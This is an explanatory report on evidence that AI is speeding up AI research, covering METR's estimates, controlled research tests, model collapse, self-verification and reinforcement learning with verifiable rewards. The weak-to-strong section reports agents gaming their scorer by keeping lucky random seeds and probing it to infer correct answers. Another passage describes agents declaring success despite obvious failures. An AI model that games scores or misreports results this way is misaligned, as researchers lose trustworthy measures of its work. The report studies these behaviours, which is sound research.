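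Time horizons have also become hard to measure. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports METR's estimate that the best public models of early 2026 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a range from 5 to 61. At an 80 per cent success rate, the horizon was only about an hour and a half. On tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers rejected at least 16 per cent of the apparent successes as illegitimate.

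Agents do much worse on real work than on METR's benchmark. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that AI reaches 80 per cent success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure already allows for ambiguous or impossible requests. METR's benchmark consists of tasks that a program can score, while real tasks are messier. METR also measures a task's length by the time a generally skilled programmer would need, and an expert on the particular project might be up to ten times faster.

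Naam also argues that the horizon on real work is growing much more slowly than the benchmarks suggest. That seems right at 80 per cent success, but the horizon appears to have grown faster at lower success rates. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 35 per cent of four-to-eight-hour tasks in October, compared with 23 per cent of two-to-four-hour tasks in March. Unless the change in delegated tasks explains this, the length of task they could handle at those success rates more than doubled in seven months. Agents seem to be getting better at long tasks while still failing at many short ones.

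OpenAI's progress looks less dramatic on the ECI. According to the Russian account of OpenAI's report, the frontier models that the company tracks have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its internal version of the index. Epoch AI's estimate is 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's figure is only 17 per cent higher, and the two versions of the index may not be strictly comparable.

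### The evidence from Anthropic

The strongest evidence of a recent acceleration comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR spent 11 weeks with internal data, including scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 staff. In passages quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimates that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is less certain of its overall estimate that the pace has doubled, and would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

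METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this, and a rough calculation shows why it would be unlikely. At Cunningham and colleagues' rate of 17 per cent more training compute per ECI point, 14 points a year correspond to roughly ninefold annual growth from chips and algorithms together. A company whose training compute was growing fourfold a year would have to increase that growth to about 35-fold a year to double the pace with chips alone.

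Faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to account for much of the acceleration, according to an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano that Naam cites. Some of that spending pays for computing power to run research agents, so this explanation partly overlaps with METR's. Naam also thinks that much of Anthropic's apparent acceleration came from catching up with its rivals, which is easier than advancing the frontier.

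According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI, though with great uncertainty. It gives little weight to informal Slack polls in which the company's staff estimated that the latest internal model made them up to 12 times as fast. METR also acknowledges that progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional than it is.

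Measured progress also depends on the choice of tests. Anthropic's index covers work that is easy to check, and may exaggerate the improvement in other work. In the spring, Todd noted in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Claude Mythos Preview represented about six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's index, while outside estimates put it on trend on Epoch AI's. Todd's best guess was that the results differ because Anthropic's index contains more coding and agent tasks. Coding and agent skills matter most for the feedback loop, so the acceleration could be real where it helps AI research and much smaller elsewhere.

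Outsiders can't check how METR divided the credit between AI and other causes, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes the work harder to check, but argues that publishing the details would show other developers how to go faster. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so their conclusion probably doesn't just reflect their expectations.

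METR saw no sign that limits on algorithms, computing power or data would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. But it has little confidence in this conclusion, and it changed its mind about particular bottlenecks several times as more evidence came in.

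## What AI systems achieve in controlled tests of AI research

A controlled test gives an AI system a research task with a fixed budget and compares the result with what people achieve. This makes AI's contribution easier to measure than it is inside a laboratory, where new chips and staff also affect progress. So far, AI systems have done best on tests that set a numerical goal and worst on tests where they have to judge for themselves what a good result is.

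### Beating a set score

Anthropic runs the same test on every new model. It gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks for the fastest version that still passes correctness checks. The model rewrites the code, runs it, measures the time and tries again. Audience Intelligence's *The Research Loop* reports that Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the original code four times as fast, according to Anthropic's announcement, which PulseAugur reproduces.

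That is a large improvement in eleven months, but it doesn't make Mythos Preview 13 times as good as a skilled engineer. The human figure covers at most a day's work, and people might get much further in a week. The starting code must also be very inefficient if someone can speed it up fourfold in a day, whereas engineers at a leading laboratory have already optimised their own code many times.

A test by METR (2026) starts from much better code. It uses the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed prediction error in the least time on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR interviewed two of the most prolific contributors and had a language model estimate the work behind each record. Each 1 per cent gain cost about $200 of labour early in the contest and about $2,500,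 or 16 hours of work, later on. A skilled person can make Anthropic's code four times as fast in less time than that.

METR uses this human rate to define an agent's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which the agent and human labour would produce the same improvement. The agent is better value than human labour only below that budget.

METR ran six models, starting from a March 2026 record of about 86 seconds and spending up to $10,000 on each over five days. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR ran the code again, because the agents had mistaken random variation for improvement. The other four had horizons of between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 made the largest real gain, about 1.5 per cent, and GPT-5.5 gained about 1 per cent. At the human rate, $10,000 would produce a gain of about 4 per cent.

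The contest's maintainer judged about 70 per cent of these two models' ideas good enough to accept, but described the changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs". The best idea was a faster way of loading data, which GPT-5.5 found by timing each step of training. The maintainer rejected other ideas as too brittle, such as stopping the run as soon as the model first reached the target.

The horizons depend heavily on the estimated cost of human work. If a 1 per cent gain cost people $1,000, Opus 4.8's horizon would fall from $3,300 to $120, and if it cost them $10,000, the horizon would rise to $14,400. METR probably underestimates the human cost, because it leaves out earlier research that contributors drew on. It also gave the agents constant access to 32 chips, which they used wastefully. Neither problem changes the size of the agents' gain, which was small.

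Newer models do much better. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* covers 153 unaided runs by 18 models in a related contest about the rule for adjusting a model's weights. Opus 4.8's best run closed 39.4 per cent of the gap to the target, and Claude Fable 5's closed 81.7 per cent. Fable 5's run lasted nearly nine days and Opus 4.8's lasted three, but after 24 hours Fable 5 was slightly ahead of Opus 4.8's final result.

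### Why the gains can run out

Even if one run of an agent can match $3,300 of human work, ten runs might not match $33,000. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) explains why by comparing the possible improvements to an algorithm with apples on a tree. A robot picks cheaply but reaches only the lower branches, while a person is slower but can reach every apple. Once one robot has cleared the lower branches, a second robot of the same height can't reach any of the remaining apples.

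In their model, the share of apples still on the tree is:

share left = s · e^(−aX − hY) + (1 − s) · e^(−hY)

Here s is the share of apples within the robots' reach, X and Y are the amounts spent on robots and people, and a and h are the rates at which robots and people find apples for a given sum. Spending on robots appears only in the first term, so it can't affect the apples they can't reach.

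Suppose the robot can reach 40 per cent of the apples and finds those five times as fast as a person for the same money. If $10,000 of human labour picks 63 per cent of the tree, the model gives these results:

| Spending | Picked by a person alone | Picked by a robot alone |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 10% | 16% |
| $4,400 | 36% | 36% |
| $8,800 | 59% | 40% |
| $30,000 | 95% | 40% |

The AI system's expenditure horizon is $4,400. Doubling that budget improves the person's result by another 23 percentage points and the AI system's by only 4. The best plan is to spend about the first $2,000 on the AI system and the rest on people.

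Each new generation of AI would then give research a one-time jump, after which people would make the same proportional progress for each hour of work as before. In models based on Jones's equation, by contrast, better AI raises the speed of research for as long as it stays in use. If companies release models often enough, a series of jumps would look like smooth progress.

The apple-picking model still allows an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and Shetty consider a robot that grows taller as the harvest increases, which represents AI research that improves the next AI. Growth sustains itself if each extra inch of height brings enough new apples within reach to add more than another inch. If each inch keeps adding less than another inch, the gains shrink from one generation to the next and growth peters out, as in Chalmers's example.

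By early 2026, AI agents had contributed changes to the NanoGPT contest, which aims to reduce a language model's training time. Two of these changes, a faster library call and a merger of two operations on the chip, each saved about 1 per cent of that time. Muon, a rule for adjusting weights that people developed in the contest, cut training time by 21 per cent, and other developers later used it in far larger models. Muon was exceptional, though, as none of the contest's more recent human contributions gained more than 8 per cent.

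METR's spending curves fit the apple-picking model less well. The two weakest AI models soon stopped improving, as it predicts, but the newer ones kept improving with each doubling of their budget, well into the thousands of dollars. The apple-picking model also assumes that the set of possible improvements is fixed. Cunningham and Shetty acknowledge that a human discovery can open up new improvements that agents can find, and that people and agents working together may find improvements that neither could find alone.

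### Research taste on a fixed problem

Finding the harder improvements probably takes research taste, the skill of choosing which problems and experiments are worth pursuing and which results to trust. Most tests of AI research measure this skill together with coding. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separates the two. The model being tested only designs experiments and interprets the results. A coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, runs each experiment on a single H100 chip and reports back. This continues until the model has used 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours have passed.

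TasteVal has eight tasks, including selecting pretraining data, fine-tuning models and making models resist hostile prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and paid them to study the relevant research before attempting the tasks. At least two experts tried each task with the same coding agent, and the best human attempt became the standard for that task. Jaffe and Sherburn then tested 20 models, with six attempts per task.

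One measure of research taste is how much chip time a researcher needs to reach a given score. If the expert needs 40 hours and the model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts' attempts. The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

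This could ease the shortage of computing power for experiments, because doubling the multiplier has the same effect as making chips twice as fast. But the models' final scores have improved much more slowly than their speed at matching experts. Relative to the experts' scores, the models' final scores have doubled about every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Both trends are possible because progress on a task tends to slow near the end. If an expert spends the last 20 hours on small refinements, a slightly better model can pass the expert's final score in half the time and then gain little more.

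Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for original ideas by having Claude Fable 5 classify 540 of the models' final submissions. None contained a component that was new to the literature, and neither did any of about 1,600 other experiments from the best runs. The human experts' submissions contained no new components either. Of these, 20 per cent tuned a known recipe, 72 per cent combined known methods and 8 per cent modified a known method. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for anyone to invent much.

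The experts interpreted results more carefully than Claude Fable 5.1, which rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. The strongest experts began by measuring how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Models also have trouble predicting the results of experiments, an ability that would let them avoid running some of them. On 1,173 past experiments, they have closed about half the gap between the accuracy of guessing that the last score will recur and the best accuracy that random variation allows. At the current pace, they would not close 90 per cent of that gap until October 2030.

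The tasks are easier than real research in one important way, since each comes with a quick and reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop is not statistically significant with so few tasks, and the lower figure is biased against the model because the experts could see their scores. An older model's multiplier fell by a similar proportion, so these results give no evidence that models improve more slowly from one to the next when the score is hidden.

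TasteVal also provides evidence on whether the feedback loop is strong enough to speed itself up. Since December 2025, the multiplier has doubled for every 4.6 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, or about 16 per cent per point (confidence interval roughly 8 to 25 per cent). In the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, the loop speeds itself up only if research productivity rises by about 15 per cent per point. But better experiments are only part of research. If computing power has two-thirds of the weight and the elasticity of substitution is one, getting 16 per cent more from each experiment raises research effort by about 11 per cent. Any help that AI gives with coding would add to that.

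This is the best evidence so far that the loop may be getting close to the threshold, but the single-chip results would have to hold for the far larger experiments at a leading laboratory. A laboratory also benefits from an AI's taste only where that taste is better than its own researchers', and Opus 4.8 was still slightly below the experts, at 0.84. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their faster trend into the AI Futures Model, which forecasts AI progress, the estimated chance that better taste alone would set off a singularity rose from 51 to 88 per cent. They call this result a naive extrapolation.

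### When the human has already gone wrong

Anthropic has tested Claude's judgement on its own staff's research. Clauday's *Anthropic Says Claude Now Writes 80% of Its Maker's Code* describes the sessions used, in which researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems from January to March 2026. According to Gaugr, Anthropic chose 129 moments from these sessions when a researcher had made a poor decision that sent the work off course for a while. Anthropic showed Claude the session up to each moment and asked what to do next. Mythos Preview improved on the researcher's decision 64 per cent of the time, up from 22 per cent for Claude in 2024.

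The 64 per cent figure is much less impressive than it sounds because of how Anthropic chose the moments. Suppose a researcher and a model are equally good, and each makes a poor decision one time in ten, independently of the other. If we look only at the moments when the researcher chose badly, the model will do better about 90 per cent of the time. Mythos Preview could therefore score 64 per cent even if its judgement were worse than the researchers' overall. These were probably difficult decisions, though, so we can't infer that the model chooses badly 36 per cent of the time in general.

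The rise from 22 to 64 per cent is better evidence, because the selection favours every model in the same way. An AI that catches two-thirds of a researcher's bad decisions would also be very useful as an adviser, provided it doesn't object to too many good ones, which the test can't measure.

### A whole project with a score

A research project also involves choosing a method, carrying it out over days and deciding when to stop. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, published by Anthropic in April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues tried to have agents do all of this on a problem in AI safety. The problem is how to train a strong model when the only available teacher is a weaker model that makes mistakes. It stands in for the difficulty people may have supervising AI that is smarter than they are.

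The score is the share of a performance gap that a method closes. It is 0 if the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 if it does as well as it would if trained on correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, with 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000.

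The agents carried out a successful project, but the comparison with people is uneven. The two researchers were tuning known methods, while the agents were free to devise new ones. The agents could also submit as many answers for scoring as they liked, so they may have partly adapted their methods to the test. Some tried many random starting points and kept the one that happened to score best. Others changed one answer at a time and used the change in score to work out which answers were correct. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks.

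The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and coding problems, while another worked on mathematics but failed on coding. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, it improved performance by only half a percentage point, which could have been chance. They suspect that they adapted it poorly, and they tested only one method, so this is weak evidence that the agents' ideas fail on large models in general. In a follow-up from August 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and flattery. The best methods reduced all ten and also worked in new conditions, and one still worked on a model 4.5 times as large.

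Wen and colleagues question whether agents need research taste if they can try enough different ideas. Without guidance, their own agents converged on a few approaches, and they did much better when people assigned each one a different starting direction. Trying many ideas is also practical only when each experiment takes little computing. Each training run in their study took less than two hours, whereas METR notes that testing a new pretraining method on a frontier model can cost millions of dollars in computing.

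### Whole projects without a score

For much research, nobody can write a program that scores the result. In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) had a chain of six AI agents attempt four machine-learning papers from start to finish. Three attempts failed during implementation or evaluation. The fourth produced a paper that passed human and AI review at Agents4Science 2025, an experimental conference that required an AI as first author. The agents drifted from their plans, forgot earlier work, declared success despite obvious failures and designed weak experiments. These problems include failures of both execution and taste.

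By the summer, execution had improved a great deal. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about controlling a language model's personality by changing its weights, and the other was about detecting when a model that works with tables of data has become less accurate. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 for running the model and further credit for chips. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

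One paper scored 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections. The agents had done all the engineering, including literature reviews, repairs to faulty computing environments and hundreds of experiments. People had to fix a bug in the agent software, but otherwise only extended the deadline and asked for clearer writing. Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed researchers beforehand, and nine of the 11 who answered had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

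The agents' first ideas were also good and resembled the authors' early approaches, but the agents tested them poorly. They tried each idea on small or artificial datasets, dropped it when the results were disappointing, and moved on to something less ambitious. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a handful of signals for detecting errors, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal existed.

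AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human experts later found, but this didn't help much because the agents added caveats to their claims rather than starting again. Both agents stopped with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. They were honest about their failures. Unlike the agents in the weak-to-strong project, they had no score to exploit, and Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating.

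Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The graders may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Some of the study's leaders disclose that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. Their survey partly guards against hindsight, since respondents had given a median chance of only 30 per cent that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. Kirgis and colleagues also repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software. The model found a more realistic dataset but otherwise failed in much the same ways, and it spent its $3,000 in just over two days.

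Newer models might do better. On TasteVal, Opus 5.5 uses experiments about 2.7 times as efficiently as Opus 4.8, the model that wrote the rejected papers. But TasteVal gives models the score that these agents lacked. A model can also get better at choosing the next experiment without learning when to abandon a project. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their test with Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5.

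The feedback loop depends partly on how much of AI development resembles the work in these two papers. Kirgis and colleagues don't know how much of the work at leading laboratories is open-ended and how much is improving a known score. If most of it is improving a known score, agents with poor research taste could still speed it up enormously. But OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with nearly all the central ideas behind two recent models, so at least some of the most important work still seems to be open-ended.

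## How a model learns from its own outputs, and why a checker matters

An automatic score can help train the next model as well as guide an agent's work on a single project. A model writes many answers, programs or proofs, a checker picks out the better ones, and training makes the model more likely to write similar ones. The improved model then produces the next batch. This is the most literal form of self-improvement, and what it can achieve depends mainly on how the checker picks the better outputs.

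### Training on everything a model writes

Suppose first that nothing picks them, and a new model trains on everything the old one writes. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, show why this can't lead to improvement by itself. If the old model assigns probabilities Q to possible texts and the new one assigns probabilities R, the new model's average training loss is:

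loss = H(Q) + D(Q‖R)

H(Q) measures how unpredictable the old model's output is and does not depend on the new model. D(Q‖R) measures how far the new model's probabilities are from the old model's. It is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise, so the best possible new model is an exact copy of the old one.

A copy trained on limited text will also lose some variety. If a rare phrase has a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing in each document, the chance that it appears in none of 1,000 documents is 37 per cent. A successor that matches those documents exactly will never use the phrase, and neither will any later generation. In the simplest case, where each generation copies the frequencies in N samples from the previous one, Zenil and colleagues calculate that diversity shrinks on average by a factor of 1 − 1/N each time. With 100 samples, 37 per cent of the diversity is left after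 100 generations. With a million samples, losing half would take almost 700,000 generations, so this effect alone does not threaten a laboratory that generates text on a huge scale.

Neural networks can degrade much faster than that because they also make errors in learning. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026) summarises experiments from 2024 in which Shumailov and colleagues trained generative models on the output of earlier ones. Errors built up over the generations, and rare events then disappeared permanently. Researchers call this model collapse. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof that a model can stop improving even if only 0.1 per cent of its training data is synthetic.

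These results depend on what else goes into the training. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* also covers research on image generators, in which loops that used only synthetic images collapsed, but loops that kept enough human-made images did not. The share of outside data can even fall towards zero without causing collapse, if it does so slowly enough. In Zenil and colleagues' model, an update that gives outside data a weight of α multiplies the model's distance from that data by 1 − α. With weights of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, only 1 per cent of the original distance is left after 99 updates, and it keeps shrinking towards zero. With weights of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the distance never falls below half the original.

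Selecting which outputs to train on makes an even bigger difference. A chess program can learn from games against itself because the rules determine who won, and a proof checker rejects an invalid proof regardless of the model's confidence. Zenil and colleagues accept that loops with this kind of external check can improve a system. Their argument applies to closed loops, in which one model produces the answers, sets the training target and judges the results.

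According to the full title of their paper, self-improvement is not near without "symbolic model synthesis", which they define broadly enough to include any system, neural or not, that builds explicit programs or hypotheses and tests them. Laboratories whose agents write code and run experiments already do this to some extent, so the argument is weak evidence against an intelligence explosion. A harder problem it raises is how to test a system that keeps getting better at many things. The rules of chess stay the same, but such a system will also need better tests, and if it writes them itself, it might make them easier to pass.

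### When a model can select its own answers

A model can select its own training answers if it recognises its mistakes well enough. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studied a loop in which a model answers each question many times, scores its own answers and trains on those that score well. The paper defines the generation-verification gap as the accuracy of the selected answers minus the accuracy of all the answers. If training reproduces the selected answers faithfully, the model's accuracy rises by about as much as the gap.

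A model can learn by selecting from its own answers only if it accepts a larger share of the right ones than of the wrong ones. Suppose that 40 of its 100 answers are right, and that it accepts 80 per cent of the right ones and 40 per cent of the wrong ones. It keeps 32 right answers and 24 wrong ones, so 57 per cent of what it keeps is right, a gap of 17 points over the original 40 per cent. If it instead accepts half of each, it keeps 20 right and 30 wrong. The selected answers are still only 40 per cent right, so the model learns nothing from the selection.

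The results for the Qwen-2 family show how much this depends on the task and the model.

| Task | Model size (weights) | Accuracy before selection | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 7 billion | 29.1% | 0.8 points |
| Trivia | 72 billion | 41.5% | 0.3 points |
| 4 × 4 Sudoku | 7 billion | 2.1% | −0.1 points |
| 4 × 4 Sudoku | 72 billion | 8.8% | 17.0 points |

A model that doesn't know the answer to a trivia question usually can't recognise it either. A Sudoku solution is much easier to check than to find, but only the largest models could check one reliably enough to learn from their own attempts.

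Repeating the loop soon stopped helping. On school mathematics problems, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, and the answers became less varied. Models also judged their own work poorly, and the most common score they gave their answers was ten out of ten.

These models are now old, and Song and colleagues found that the gap, as a share of the possible improvement, grew with pretraining compute, so current models can probably gain more from each round. But the number of useful rounds was about the same for models with 7 billion and 72 billion weights, so a bigger model may not keep improving for more rounds. The review by Zhang and colleagues also cites evidence that models can't reliably correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and often do worse after revising it.

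The trivia result may be too pessimistic. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, taught open models invented facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease. The models consistently learned to recognise the right answer before they could produce it. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash showed a similar pattern with real stock prices and basketball scores. They could recall and recognise widely reported facts, could only recognise more obscure ones, and could do neither with the most obscure.

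This test is easier in one way, because the models judged answers that someone else supplied. In Song and colleagues' experiment, they had to catch their own mistakes, which they presumably found plausible. A gap like this might help a model recall facts that it has half learned, but it can't supply facts that were never in the training data. A model can also fail to catch old errors. When the researchers changed an invented fact and trained the models on the new version, the models gave the new answer but often accepted both versions as correct.

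### Reinforcement learning with a checker

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses an automatic checker instead of the model's own judgement. The model makes a group of attempts at the same task, often eight or sixteen, and a program gives each attempt a score of 1 if the final answer is correct or the code passes its tests, and 0 if not. The training program then compares each score with the rest of the group before it adjusts the weights. A common way to make the comparison is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which gives each attempt an "advantage":

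advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose two of eight attempts pass. The mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each passing attempt gets an advantage of 0.75/0.43, or about 1.73, and each failing one gets −0.25/0.43, or about −0.58. Training therefore pushes each success up three times as hard as it pushes each failure down. The advantages add up to zero because there are three times as many failures as successes.

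| Passes out of eight | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None passed | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | None failed |

If the attempts all fail or all pass, every score equals the group mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that a model therefore learns least from the problems it most needs to learn from.

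This happens often with hard problems. Zhou (2026) calculates in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* that if a model solves a problem one time in a hundred, 92 per cent of its groups of eight attempts will contain no success. Researchers often leave such problems out. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) first gave each model 16 attempts at every problem, then kept only the problems it solved at least once but not every time.

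The checker also evaluates only the result. If a model makes two errors that cancel out and reaches the right answer, the attempt gets full credit and training reinforces both errors.

### Which tasks are easiest to train on

The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, proposes what he calls the verifier's law: the easier it is to verify solutions to a task, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He adds that AI will solve every task that is both possible to solve and easy to verify. Ease of verification, in this sense, has five parts:

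- Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Checking a solution takes only a few seconds.
- Many solutions can go through the check at once.
- The result of the check closely matches the solution's real quality.
- The check can rank solutions, and not only pass or fail them.

Some tasks are much easier to check than to do, and others are the reverse. Anyone can propose a new diet in a minute, but it takes years to find out whether it makes people healthier. Developers can sometimes make checking easier by preparing aids in advance, such as an answer key for a mathematics problem or a thorough set of tests for a program.

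Wei's main evidence is that AI has solved most proposed benchmarks, and that most of them are easy to verify. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because, as Wei notes, benchmarks that are hard to score rarely become popular. Many solved benchmarks would therefore be easy to verify even if AI were improving just as fast at everything else. The way RLVR works is better evidence for the law, since the training needs many reliable scores. But a model can't learn from even a good checker if every attempt fails, so it also needs some chance of success at the start.

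The law helps explain which parts of AI research models learn first. Making a small training run faster comes close to meeting all five conditions, but choosing a pretraining method for the next frontier model does not, because reliable tests are slow and expensive. Wei observes that Google's AlphaEvolve concentrates on one problem at a time. A laboratory can benefit from a good solution to a valuable problem even if it teaches the model nothing general and the same approach doesn't work elsewhere.

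### New ability or more reliable ability

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) has greatly improved models' scores in mathematics and programming, but it may only make them more reliable at problems they could already solve occasionally. If so, each round of RLVR would leave less to gain from what the model learned in pretraining, and a laboratory would need a new pretrained model to keep making progress.

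Researchers test this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For a problem that the model solves with probability p on each attempt:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model solves a problem on 1 per cent of attempts, its pass@1 is 1 per cent, but its pass@256, the chance that at least one of 256 attempts succeeds, is 92 per cent. Training can raise one of these measures while lowering the other. For example, a model that solves one problem half the time and another 1 per cent of the time has an average pass@1 of about 26 per cent and an average pass@256 of 96 per cent. If training raises the first probability to 90 per cent and cuts the second to zero, average pass@1 rises to 45 per cent while average pass@256 falls to 50 per cent.

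In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Models trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) did better with one attempt, but their base models overtook them when each had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9 per cent more problems than its trained version at 128 attempts. The base models were also fairly likely to produce the reasoning that the trained models used. Training on a stronger model's solutions, however, did let models solve new problems.

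There is a theoretical reason to expect this. Ni, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?*, consider training that rewards correct answers but penalises the model for moving away from its base. If the base model solves a problem with probability Q, the ideal trained model solves it with probability:

aQ / (1 − Q + aQ)

Here a measures how strongly training favours correct answers. If a is 100, a 1 per cent chance of success becomes 50 per cent, but a one-in-a-million chance only becomes one in 10,000, and a zero chance stays at zero. The formula treats each problem separately, but in real training the model uses the same weights for every problem, so practice on one can raise the chance of solving another.

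Suppose a model gets each step of a 50-step problem right 80 per cent of the time, and errors are independent. It will solve the whole problem about once in 70,000 attempts, so it would almost certainly fail 256 times in a row. If practice on shorter problems raises its accuracy to 95 per cent per step, it will solve the long problem about 8 per cent of the time, although it has learned no new kind of step. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RLVR produces new abilities in this way, since a model that is more reliable at each step can solve whole problems it almost never solved before.

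Several researchers have also questioned what the fall in pass@256 means. Wen, Liu and Zheng (2026) argue that RLVR favours correct reasoning and reduces the lucky guesses that can inflate pass@k. This is a fair objection in mathematics, where a model can reach the right answer by bad reasoning. But Yue and colleagues had already checked by hand 25 very hard school mathematics problems that a base model had solved, and found sound reasoning in at least one of its answers for 24 of them. In programming, guesses are very unlikely to pass a full set of tests.

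Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, attribute the collapse to training for too long. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training problems, pass@1 rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 per cent. Early in training, the model became able to solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number of others.

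The newly solved problems are weaker evidence of new ability than they seem. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average has a 77 per cent chance of failing 256 times in a row, so the base model may already have been able to solve some of them. A second experiment is more persuasive because the researchers trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, and pass@256 still rose above the base model's level on difficult benchmarks. Their method could learn from these problems because, unlike GRPO, it penalises wrong answers even when the whole group fails. Still, penalising common wrong answers might only have made the model more likely to give right answers it could already produce.

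Zhou also finds that much of the loss is avoidable. It is concentrated in problems the base model rarely solves, because training on other problems can erase the rare correct solutions before they appear in a sampled group. Keeping the model close to its base on these problems improved both pass@1 and pass@256 compared with ordinary GRPO. This preserves the base model's existing abilities but doesn't add new ones.

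Cai and colleagues used a teacher model to extend what five models could already do. Ordinary RLVR lowered the models' average pass@256 by 0.5 points. They then ran three rounds of training in which the teacher first supplied worked solutions to about 20 hard problems, and pass@256 ended up 9.8 points above the base models. A small amount of new information therefore produced a large gain, but the most capable model has no stronger model to learn from.

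Looking inside a model has not settled the matter. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) followed a model with a billion weights through RLVR on school mathematics. The model's internal signals of reasoning errors hardly changed, which they take as evidence that it was only becoming more reliable. But its pass@256 rose from 94.5 to 96.9 per cent, the opposite of what Yue and colleagues found. That rise amounts to about three of the 128 problems tested, too few to support either side.

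Some of the strongest evidence for the reliability view comes from experiments, cited by Rahman and colleagues, in which random or incorrect rewards sometimes improved models as much as correct ones. Those gains can't have come from the rewards, which contained no useful information, so the ability must already have been in the model.

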